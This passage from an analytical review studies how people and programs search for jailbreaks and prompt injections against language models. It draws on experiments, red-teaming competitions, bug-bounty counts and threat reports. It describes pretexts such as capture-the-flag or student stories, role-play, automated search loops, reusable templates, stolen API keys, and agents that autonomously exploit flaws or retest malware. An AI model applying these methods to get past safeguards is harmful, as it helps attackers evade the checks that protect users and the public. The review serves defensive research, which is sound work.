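An experiment can also record failed attempts. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story. Half were novices and half were experts, based on how they rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and leave whenever they wanted.

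Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the fake story, as did 11 of the 46 experts, and the model refused every time. Then 21 of the novices made small changes, such as telling the model to ignore its restrictions, and these also failed. An attacker who knew the defence would have skipped both steps, but a direct request takes only a few seconds and helps someone who doesn't know the defence learn where the refusals start.

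Yu and colleagues found that experts mostly copied existing jailbreaks. Forty-one of them did so to some degree, often reusing the same keywords and the same names for imaginary AI systems. The novices' prompts were more varied, and some novices invented a kind of cover story that the researchers had not seen before and that worked at least once for everyone who tried it. The experts still did better overall, and some novices never got past a refusal. A defender who blocked only the published patterns would probably have stopped more of the experts' attempts than the novices'.

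ChatGPT's help made no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.12). With 46 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the 2023 model often refused to help. Nine participants asked it directly for a jailbreak, without success. The result is very weak evidence about attackers who have today's models to help them.

Yu and colleagues then took 766 failed attempts, about eight per participant, and gave them to a program that rewrote each one up to 100 times and scored the answers. The program turned 729 into successes. The 37 that still failed were short, simple requests of the kind novices made at the start. Most of the prompts people gave up on could therefore have been rewritten into working jailbreaks.

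The experiment doesn't show that people give up irrationally early. The program borrowed its improvements from jailbreaks already known to work, which the participants did not have in front of them. Every participant received the same $15 gift card however well they did, so they had no financial reason to make a ninth attempt. Someone who badly wanted the fake story might have kept going. Participants were also told to keep each query to a single conversation, which limited what they could learn from a long exchange.

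People's theories about what works were not very reliable either. After the experiment, participants suggested two further strategies. Neither worked in the researchers' limited test, although an interviewee had described one of them, gradual escalation, to Inie and colleagues. Unlike Shen and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found that longer prompts succeeded more often, with a correlation of about 0.2. The seven participants who asked ChatGPT to make their prompts more complicated may have been right, but length explains only a small part of the difference in prompts' success.

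### Two million conversations

Interviews and experiments cover few people. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) gathered 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, some from general chatbot users and some from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They analysed a sample of 103,981 with 12 measures of complexity, including length, vocabulary variety, reading difficulty and how far a program could compress the text.

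One study compared jailbreaks with normal conversations using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen message from one group scores higher than one from the other, minus the probability that it scores lower. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no tendency either way. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, where a delta of 0.20 means the jailbreak was longer about 60% of the time.

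Creo and colleagues conclude that human jailbreakers are "stuck" at a level of complexity not much above that of ordinary conversation. On this view, the main danger for developers is that academics will publish attacks that ordinary people could not have invented. If that were right, an evaluator could safely plan for attackers of limited sophistication.

The weak point is how they identified jailbreaks. A program scored each message for toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or threatening language. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's text scored above 0.5, and as a successful one if the model's answer did too. This method would put a user who politely obtained instructions for a weapon in the normal group, and would count someone who swore at the chatbot about the weather as a failed jailbreaker.

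Shen and colleagues' data suggest that this method misses many successful jailbreaks. The researchers also scored answers for toxicity, using a different program but the same threshold. Only 0.01% of answers to prompts from the DAN group, the most widely shared jailbreaks of 2023, were toxic. Even for the group of prompts that explicitly called for swearing, the figure was about 22%. Creo and colleagues' test would therefore miss nearly all successful uses of DAN.

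Mislabelling of this kind pushes a measured difference towards zero. Let *s* be the share of real jailbreaks in the group labelled as jailbreaks, *r* their share in the group labelled normal, and δ the true difference. If the labelling errors are unrelated to complexity, then

measured difference = (*s* − *r*) × δ

If a third of the conversations labelled as jailbreaks were real jailbreaks and hardly any of the normal conversations were, a large true difference of 0.6 would appear as 0.2, the figure for length. Nobody knows the real shares, but when Creo and colleagues read a sample from the three collections with the most adventurous users, they found that most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts.

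Even perfect labels would not support the conclusion about search, because a message's complexity does not show how hard it was to find. Someone can paste a complex 500-word prompt from Reddit without doing any work, while someone else may spend an afternoon finding one plain sentence that gets an answer. Creo and colleagues measured the wording of messages, but not how many attempts came before them, what the person had already ruled out or where the idea came from.

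They also argue from the shape of the data that jailbreak complexity has a ceiling. None of their measures followed a power law, in which extreme values are fairly common. But the exponential and lognormal distributions they tested as alternatives have no upper limit either. Extremely complex jailbreaks would be rarer under those distributions, but one is enough if other people can copy it.

In the one collection that covered a long period, the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023, around the time of a model update. Most users apparently did not respond to a stricter model by writing more elaborate messages. The people who posted jailbreaks may have behaved differently, since Shen and colleagues found that the average length of new jailbreaks peaked in the months when OpenAI released updates. Both findings would make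 sense if a small group adapts its jailbreaks and everyone else waits to use them.

### What has changed since 2025

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attacks from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and Twitter between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Attacks that relied on psychological manipulation, such as role-play, worked better than technical tricks. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees had predicted this two years earlier, reasoning that developers can block a fixed trick more easily than they can decide what counts as an appropriate answer.

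Gasmi and colleagues found that attacks that worked on one model often failed on others. In 2023, by contrast, the best jailbreaks written for ChatGPT also succeeded on at least 91% of attempts against models from four other developers. If this change is general, a person who copies a prompt now has to find a recent one that works on their particular model. The comparison is loose because Gasmi and colleagues gathered their attacks differently. On Reddit, for example, their system favoured threads with many comments relative to votes, which may have picked out prompts that people were arguing about.

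Old jailbreaks have also become much less useful against the best-defended models. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026) reports how many known jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue still worked on three successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN finished testing. 0DIN makes a scanner for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing that some jailbreaks survive, but it still found a large decline.

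Copying individual prompts may therefore have become less useful than recombining their parts. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes a jailbreak that worked on models from several companies and finds that it used only techniques that had been public for years. The post also cites FAR.AI's jailbreaks, which were built from known components, as similar evidence. Both cases involve safety researchers, so they show what a patient person can do with public material, but not how many people do it.

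### Publishing, withholding and reporting

Many of the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed published what worked for them. An attacker who cared only about future successes would tell no one, because developers read jailbreak forums and patch what they find there. Some interviewees wanted attention, and some wanted developers to fix the problem. They were careful to credit other people's ideas. Only one reported being criticized for publishing, by someone who thought the publicity would make jailbreaking more popular.

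Other communities kept their prompts private. Shen and colleagues traced one group of jailbreaks that began on Discord and took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The prompts spread slowly because Discord users had explicitly asked others not to post them in public, to avoid detection. These users were anticipating the defender's reaction, as a player in a Stackelberg game does. A red team that relied on public prompts would have missed these jailbreaks for more than three months.

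Researchers who would rather report a jailbreak to the model's developer often find it difficult. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to do so, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They want AI companies to adopt the rules for responsible disclosure that software security developed decades ago. The LessWrong post's author found it extremely difficult to coordinate a report to several companies, because their procedures differed widely and some had none.

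Disclosing a jailbreak became more consequential in June 2026, when export controls on Fable 5 cut off users' access to the model. According to Anthropic, the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. 0DIN instead blames a jailbreak that Pliny the Liberator had published a few days before the controls. Anthropic is the better source on this point because it dealt with the government directly. Jailbreakers who enjoy having access to new models now have a reason to keep quiet that they didn't have in 2023, while those who want to make a point about safety have a stronger reason to disclose what they find.

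The supply of public jailbreaks therefore depends on the decisions of a few productive people, and it could shrink without models becoming any safer. It could also grow suddenly if one of them changed their mind.

### How these habits depart from full rationality

None of these studies tracked all of a real jailbreaker's attempts, which competition logs can record, and they provide little evidence about criminals or state-backed groups. They do identify specific departures from fully rational search that an evaluator can look for. Several of these departures are reasonable responses to limited time and information, or reflect different goals, so defenders should expect them to persist even among skilled attackers.

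| Observed habit | Assumption about the rational attacker | How the habit departs from it | Why it may still be sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from popular or familiar prompts | Compares every option and picks the best | Obscure prompts that work better never come up for comparison | Copying takes minutes, and popular prompts were the better bet until OpenAI's update |
| Trusting intuition and keeping few records | Estimates every chance of success correctly | A few refusals can rule out a method that works, and one lucky success can recommend a poor one | Model updates soon make old records useless |
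| Opening with a direct request | Knows the defence | Novices spend attempts on requests that the model is almost certain to refuse | A direct request takes seconds and shows where refusals begin |
| Stopping at "good enough", or leaving after a few failures | Takes the highest payoff available and can try without limit | People abandon attempts that a little more work would have turned into successes | Time has a cost, and many people have little to gain from success |
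| Playing for fun, attention or public safety | Wants the same thing as every other attacker and gains only from success | A failed attack can be rewarding, and a new trick can be worth more than a reliable one | The goals differ, so no mistake need be involved |
| Publishing some prompts and withholding others | Leaves other attackers' options unchanged | One post gives thousands of people a new option and shows the developer what to patch | Publishing earns credit or gets a flaw fixed, and withholding keeps a prompt working for longer |

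## Measuring effort and success when many people attack the same target

Competition platforms record every attempt, including the failures that people never post on forums. Crucible, a free website run by the security company Dreadnode, sets puzzles in which players try to make a language model reveal a secret, produce a specified phrase or misuse a tool. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of Crucible's logs, from February 2024 to March 2025, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges.

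Many of these puzzles are not strictly jailbreaks, and most ran on models that were already weak at the time, such as GPT-3.5. The success rates are therefore poor evidence about current systems. The record of how hard each person tried is more useful.

The median user made 18 attempts, while the mean was 128. One user made 37,698 attempts, almost 18% of the total, and without that person the mean would drop to about 106. Taking the mean as typical would overestimate the usual effort about sevenfold.

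The same logs give very different success rates, depending on what the evaluator counts.

| What counts as one case | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A single query | 1.97% |
| One user's work on one challenge | 48.8% |
| A user, who succeeds by solving at least one challenge | 58.9% |
| A challenge, which falls if at least one user solves it | 100% |

The first two rows are compatible because users averaged about 32 attempts on each challenge they tried. The third row means that 41.1% of users solved no challenges. In the last row, the challenge with the fewest solvers had seven.

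The query rate also depends on where people spend their effort. One of the hardest challenges, tricking an AI agent into running system commands, received 55,201 attempts, more than a quarter of the total. Only 0.03% of those attempts worked, and 14 of the 311 people who tried the challenge succeeded. Leaving that challenge out would raise the overall query rate to about 2.6%, with no change in anyone's skill or any model's defences. Someone who wanted to solve as many challenges as possible would have tried others instead, but people who attack models for fun may prefer the hard ones.

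### Automation and the people who chose it

Mulla and colleagues also compared people who typed their attacks by hand with people who wrote programs to send them. They divided the logs into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They used the speed and volume of requests, a trained classifier and two AI judges to decide which sessions were automated. If a user automated any session on a challenge, they counted all of that user's work on the challenge as automated.

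Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the automated cases and 47.6% of the manual ones. Among the automated cases, the rate was 76.9% for the 160 that were purely automated and 63.1% for the 187 that mixed the two methods.

Automation was rare, occurring in 347 of the 6,627 combinations of one user and one challenge, or 5.2%. The paper incorrectly calls this figure a share of users in one place and a share of attacks in another. The number of people who ever automated could be as low as 12, if each did so on nearly every challenge, or as high as 347, which would be 21% of all users.

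Programs probably sent a much larger share of the attempts. Manual sessions averaged eight attempts, so the 18,944 manual sessions account for about 152,000 and leave roughly 30% of the total for programs. This estimate is rough because the paper's session figures are inconsistent. It reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session, but 868 sessions of that length would total nearly twice the whole dataset. Still, a defender who expected programs to send only 5% of the traffic would probably be greatly underestimating their share.

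People chose whether to automate, so the gap between 69.5% and 47.6% doesn't measure what automation would do for an ordinary user. Those who can write an attack program are probably more skilled to begin with. Any session with more than 1,000 requests counted as automated, so that group also includes more persistent people, who solve more puzzles whatever tools they use. But someone who solved a puzzle by hand in two minutes had no reason to write a program, so the automated group contains fewer easy wins.

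Mulla and colleagues suggest that people automate more on hard challenges, which might exaggerate automation's advantage. Reweighting the manual solve rates in their table to match the challenges on which people automated gives about 48%, almost exactly the published manual rate. The choice of challenges therefore explains little of the gap, and the remaining possible explanations are skill, persistence and automation itself.

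The 95% who worked by hand may have been right to do so, because writing a program makes sense only once a puzzle has proved hard. When manual work succeeded, it took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated work. One player obtained a secret by hand on the twelfth attempt. On a different challenge, an automated session succeeded on the 614th attempt, and few people would have typed that many variations.

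### Programs and people against the same defences

In an October 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They had both programs and people attack some of the same targets. They describe each attack as a loop in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, and uses the most promising ones to propose more.

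One program used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model to produce more of what has scored well. It had 32 sessions of five rounds for each target. Another program searched without changing the model. Its language model read a selection of past attempts and the target's responses, then wrote eight new variants at a time. A second model scored the results from 1 to 10, so that the program could distinguish near misses from clear failures. This search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

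The search succeeded 71% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by PIGuard, a filter, and 47% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with the Spotlighting defence. But GPT-5 Mini was also harder to attack without any defence, with a success rate of 75%.

MELON detects prompt injection by running the model a second time on a different task and checking whether it takes the same actions. On one model, the search already beat MELON 76% of the time without being told how the defence worked. When it was given those details, it succeeded 95% of the time. This is a rare direct measurement of how much a worst-case attacker gains from knowing the defence.

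Nasr and colleagues held an online competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not tell participants which defences they might face. Twenty-nine scenarios also appeared in the automated search, so the human and automated results can be compared on those.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
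| All participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries each | 69% |

Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat the search program by about two scenarios, and the program beat the other two people. This is too little evidence to conclude that either skilled people or programs are generally better.

The crowd's lead is larger, but Nasr and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The crowd succeeded on a scenario if any one participant did, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search ran only once, without restarts. The search's results varied a lot from run to run, so restarts would probably have helped. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and the researchers suspect that several parallel searches would help more than one longer search.

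The paper also found people more efficient than programs, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. But that figure appears to count only the successful person's queries. If 500 people each made 50 queries, the total would be 25,000. Participants also spent much more effort on some scenarios than on others, which a program doesn't do.

All 29 scenarios also involve prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues used only automated attacks against the jailbreak defences. Software can check whether an agent sent the wrong email, but a jailbreaker may need a long and accurate answer to a dangerous question, which is harder to check. The crowd might have the same advantage at jailbreaking, but Nasr and colleagues didn't test this.

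Most individual submissions failed, even in scenarios that the crowd broke. With MELON in place, between 1% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Some of these rates are hard to interpret. Attacks succeeded more often on five of six models when a filter called PromptGuard was added, and on one of them the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The increase more plausibly came from the competition's scoring, which rewarded the shortest successful prompt. A player who had found a working attack therefore had a reason to submit many trimmed versions, each of which could count as another success.

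### Why a crowd can approach a best response

The arithmetic of repeated attempts also applies to a crowd. If 100 people each have an independent 3% chance of breaking a scenario, the crowd succeeds about 95% of the time. If person *j* has chance *p*ⱼ, the crowd's chance is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

A crowd of attackers comes close to a best response, even though each member alone falls far short, because the organisers keep only the best result. Nobody has to know in advance which idea will work. The crowd's result is the best of the attacks its members happen to try, whereas a worst-case attacker would find the best of all possible attacks. The crowd's result approaches that worst case as more people try more kinds of attack.

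The crowd has to be varied for this to work. If all 100 people copied one prompt that either always worked on the scenario or always failed, the crowd would do no better than one person. Weak players can therefore be worth having. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, for instance, novices came up with a new kind of cover story.

The pooled result describes a single attacker only if people share what they find. It is useful for testing whether anyone can break a system, but estimating harm requires knowing how much results vary between individuals and roughly how quickly successful attacks spread.

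### A competition with 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by the AI security company Gray Swan. The attacks had to make an AI agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of this in its reply to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

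Effort was again very uneven. The 50 most active people, about 11% of the participants, made roughly 88% of the attempts, and the 50 most successful had a similar share of the successes. If these were mostly the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, and had more successes mainly because they kept trying.

The measured gap between two models also depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. Attacks succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, a 17-fold difference. But participants found at least one successful attack in all 37 main scenarios for Gemini and in 13 of the 37 for Claude, less than a threefold difference. Both models are now old, and the organisers had asked for any extra filters to be turned off.

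For every model, total successes rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated. Many of these successes reused an idea that had already worked, so the steady rise does not rule out diminishing returns from a crowd's attempts. For example, 63 nearly identical attacks together covered 21 scenarios and nine models. For several models, the line became steeper at points that may mark the discovery of a reusable template. Four of the five main templates each came from a single user.

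The successes may have come from a few rare discoveries that were then reused many times. Each template can succeed on many combinations of model and scenario, so the total number of successes could keep climbing even as new discoveries became much harder to make. A better test of diminishing returns would plot the number of scenarios broken for the first time, which must eventually level off because there are only 37 scenarios.

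Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also transferred best to other models. The researchers replayed the 44 sampled attacks that had beaten it, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on a weak model may therefore learn little that helps against a strong one.

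People did not concentrate on the methods that worked best. The researchers sorted the attempts into about 25 strategies, and the average attempt used four. The most successful strategy appeared in about 14,000 attempts and worked in 4.3% of them, while the most popular appeared in about 139,000 and worked in 3.5%. A fully rational attacker who knew these rates would prefer the more successful strategy, other things being equal. But nobody knew them during the competition, and one person would need nearly 5,000 attempts with each strategy to tell the two rates apart reliably. Limited information is enough to explain why people kept using a slightly worse method.

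The people who enter these competitions also change over time. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, interviewed the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, the weakest chatbots failed within minutes, while the strongest took many hours to break but usually failed within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

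Attacking today's agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson believes fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, although the contest's online community still has about 15,000 members. Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for its October 2026 competition. Fredrikson has a commercial interest in making the attacks sound difficult, but if he is right, a system may survive longer partly because fewer skilled people are attacking it.

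### Hours spent looking for a universal jailbreak

The best data on jailbreaking effort come from Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and an estimated 183 actively participated. Those participants spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or roughly 26 hours each, which is far more than most of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed would spend on an attack.

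The interval is wide because the estimate relies on surveys. Anthropic paid $50 per response, regardless of the hours reported, and spent just under $3,000, so it estimated everyone's effort from at most about 60 responses.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for three later systems. The paper defines a high-risk jailbreak as one that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

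| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | about 113,000 |
| Two-stage version of the second system | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |

The tasks on Crucible are too different for a useful comparison, although these jailbreaks are thousands of times rarer per query than the successes there. Comparing the three systems is more reasonable, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four high-risk jailbreaks, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The second row alone is therefore weak evidence of an improvement. The third row strengthens that evidence, although the bounty's questions and payments had changed by then, and what organisers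 ask of a red team can affect what it finds.

Four of the jailbreaks against the first system worked on all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. One jailbreak against the second system worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. No jailbreak against the two-stage version got answers to all eight questions at a level of detail similar to an unprotected model's. High-risk jailbreaks against that version took an average of 33 hours to find. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak against a final version in more than 1,700 hours of attack.

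An average discovery time includes only the people who succeeded. If ten people each work for 30 hours and one finds a jailbreak, the discovery time is 30 hours, but the group worked for 300 hours in total. A defender can use the discovery time to estimate how soon a lucky or talented attacker might break through. The group total is closer to the time an ordinary attacker should expect to need, and an organiser can calculate it only by recording the hours of people who found nothing.

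In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty's participants had made 569,000 queries without finding one. A large, motivated crowd can therefore fall well short of a best response, so the lack of a universal jailbreak in the last 1,700 hours is good evidence about attackers like these participants but weaker evidence about the best attackers.

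### When giving up early makes sense

If successes tend to come early, someone who stops after a few failures may lose very little. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested an automated search that refined its prompts over at most three steps. Against Claude Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came at the first step, and against Fable 5.1, 364 of 670 did. These totals differ slightly from the counts of confirmed jailbreaks elsewhere in the study, so the shares are approximate.

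The search covered 7,826 harmful requests. Against Fable 5, it succeeded on about 3.2% of them at the first step and on an average of about 1.5% of the remaining requests at each of the next two steps. Together, the two later steps produced nearly half of the successes. Whether they were worth taking depends on the value of a success and the resources each step uses.

Let *v* be the value of a success, *c* the cost of one more attempt, and *h* the chance that the next attempt works, given that all the earlier ones have failed. If *h* keeps falling, a rational attacker should continue as long as

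*h* × *v* > *c*

The chance does fall when requests differ in difficulty, because each failure suggests that this request is one of the hard ones. With the Beta distribution from the first section, the chance after *k* failures is

*h* = *α* / (*α* + *β* + *k*)

With α = 0.4 and β = 19.6, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 2% at the start, 1% after 20 failures and about 0.3% after 100. An attacker who values a success at 100 times the effort of an attempt should stop after 20 failures, and one who values it at 1,000 times the effort should stop after 380. These numbers are only illustrative, but a hobbyist who stops after about 20 attempts could be behaving rationally.

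Automation and persistence go together partly because an attacker should tolerate more failures when each attempt takes less effort. A program that cuts the effort per attempt to a tenth moves the stopping point as much as a tenfold increase in the value of success. With such a program, the second attacker should stop after 3,980 failures instead of 380. A defender can lower the stopping point by making each attempt take more effort, for instance with account bans or rate limits.

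If an attacker would be equally happy with any of several targets, and has no reason to think one is easier than another, the best plan is to switch after the first failure, because an untried target still has the full 2% chance. Someone who moves quickly between puzzles may therefore be following this plan, even if they look impatient. An attacker who needs a particular answer has to keep the same goal but can still try another model.

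The argument fails if people learn from their failures, because *h* may then rise. Against one of the 12 defences, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning program made little progress until it found a few partial successes, then improved abruptly. An attacker who stopped just before that point would have badly underestimated the chance that further attempts would succeed.

On Crucible, people who solved a challenge spent a median of 22 minutes on it, and people who failed spent a median of 42. Most of those who failed therefore worked longer than the typical solver, so they don't seem to have given up too soon. But they may have been less skilled or chosen harder challenges, and we can't tell from the logs whether they would have succeeded if they had continued.

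An organiser could learn more by varying the prize at random. People who weigh effort against reward should persist longer when success pays more. If participants stop at the same point whatever the prize, they are probably following a habit, and a defender might be able to plan around it.

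## Checking what malicious users do

Most of the evidence on how people search for jailbreaks comes from people who mean little harm. Hobbyists publish their prompts and contestants let organisers record every attempt, while criminals and government hackers have good reasons to avoid both. If malicious users search differently, a defender who relies on this evidence may prepare for the wrong attackers.

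A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose hobbyists make 98% of jailbreak attempts and copy public prompts 90% of the time, while malicious users make the other 2% and copy 10% of the time. Copied prompts then account for 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 88%, of attempts. A filter that caught every copied prompt would stop 88% of attempts but only 10% of the malicious ones. The error could also be in the opposite direction, since malicious users might copy more than hobbyists.

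The companies that run the models can check what malicious users do, because they can read the conversations. Google has published the most useful series of reports, which runs from January 2025 to November 2026.

### Google's reports

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) examined what government-backed hacking and propaganda groups typed into the Gemini web app. Google's analysts were already tracking these groups and matched them to Gemini accounts. Hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, mostly for research, translation and fixing code. The Chinese groups' requests resembled those of an IT administrator trying to save time.

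Google found only "a handful of cases" in which anyone tried a public jailbreak. These users pasted in the prompt and added their own request, such as one for basic malware instructions. Others reworded a refused request or sent it again unchanged. According to Google, none of this worked. One group used a public jailbreak and got some harmless code, then a refusal. It tried a different public jailbreak to get a tool for knocking websites offline, was refused again and left the session.

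That group behaved much like the novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment, even though a government backed it. Leaving may still have been sensible, because a jailbreak is only as useful as what the model adds to an attacker's other options. A professional hacking group can write or find a simple attack tool without Gemini.

By November 2025, some users had found an approach that worked. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini declined. The hacker then claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players legally attack practice systems, and got useful help. They reused the story in many other requests. An Iranian group posed as students with a final project or as people writing a paper.

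This is closer to rational search than anything in the January report. The hacker learned from a refusal, changed the story and kept using the one that worked. But reusing one story also made the requests easier to recognise, and Google says it used the case to strengthen its classifiers and the model. Such a story is hard to block completely without turning away some legitimate users because, as Google points out, the same questions would be harmless from a real contestant.

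Google's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes more elaborate invented scenarios. A Chinese state group gave Gemini the role of a security expert, made up a testing exercise and asked for an analysis of weaknesses at specific US targets. In another case, a developer wrote malware that requested small pieces of code from Gemini while running. Google judged that these requests would not look malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware. Counting how often a model refuses openly harmful requests would therefore reveal nothing about this method.

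Google's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported similar role-playing but gave more detail about accounts. Some groups used or tried to use software that signs up for premium accounts automatically, and some exploited free trials. One Chinese group used tools that pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and share the cost. These methods make account bans less effective, because an attacker with a steady supply of new accounts loses little when one is banned. Google added that attackers had made no breakthrough in getting past the core protections of leading models.

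The May report also shows why prompt counts can mislead. A North Korean group sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check attack code. On Crucible, a count that high would indicate a very persistent attacker. But this group used most of its prompts to do the analysis and checking, so we can infer little from the count about how hard it had to try to get past Gemini's safeguards.

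The last two reports concentrate on AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Google's September 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, reports that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and scale up attacks, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The November 2026 edition describes a move from basic prompting to frameworks in which several agents work together. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one such framework acted without human input to exploit flaws that already had patches.

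An attacker's use of an agent changes what a defender can learn from a conversation. If the agent writes most of the messages, the length of the attack may no longer depend on human habits such as leaving after two refusals.

Across the series, malicious users appear to go from clumsy copying to autonomous attacks in under two years. Some of that change is probably real, but Google also widened its search. The first report covered known government groups on one web app. Later ones added criminal forums, malware samples, investigations of break-ins and tools made by other companies. Google might have found better-organised misuse in January 2025 if it had looked in all those places then.

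### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Like Google, Anthropic found that attackers worked hard to get cheap access. Many stole API keys, which let software use a model at the key owner's expense. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist's software rotated the keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

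An attacker can resell a stolen key or use it to run computing at the victim's expense, and the victim looks responsible for the misuse. A defender who bans the account punishes the victim, while the attacker moves to the next key.

A Russian-speaking propaganda operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce content for a radio station and to score the station's staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political scoring, the operator kept it under a neutral label. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants, which was meant to draw security forces to them. When Claude refused, the operator settled for claims from anonymous sources. An attacker model that scores each attempt as a success or a failure can't represent this partial success.

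Some of these groups were also much better organised than the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed. Propaganda teams stored instructions in files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Some shared lists of approved sources and rules for avoiding detection. One operator was preparing a course to teach the method.

In Anthropic's report, a Russian espionage group comes closest to a worst-case attacker. Its agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt and retested it until it passed. The group was adapting to a particular defence, but that defence was antivirus software rather than a model's safeguards. Attackers can often test malware on their own machines without alerting anyone. Testing jailbreaks against a model on a company's servers exposes every attempt to the company, so the same strategy is riskier.

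After one method worked against an AI company's testing system, a financially motivated Russian-speaking group tried it on about 30 AI companies in four days with only small changes. The group also tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. It reused a method when doing so took little effort and tried new ones when the potential reward was large, which roughly matches the stopping rule in the previous section.

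Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Stronger safeguards may have driven attackers to other Claude models, or attackers may have used the stronger models without getting caught. Attackers also had less time to misuse Fable 5, which was released only about three months before the period ended and was unavailable for part of that time. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that attackers choose easier targets.

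### Buying access instead of searching

A malicious user can also pay someone else to find the jailbreak. In August 2026, ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, published an investigation of Kriminal, a chatbot marketed to criminals by its operators. Kriminal has a public website, and Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* lists five price levels, from free to $99 a month. The cheapest paid plan costs $12.99 for about 200 messages, or about 6.5 cents each.

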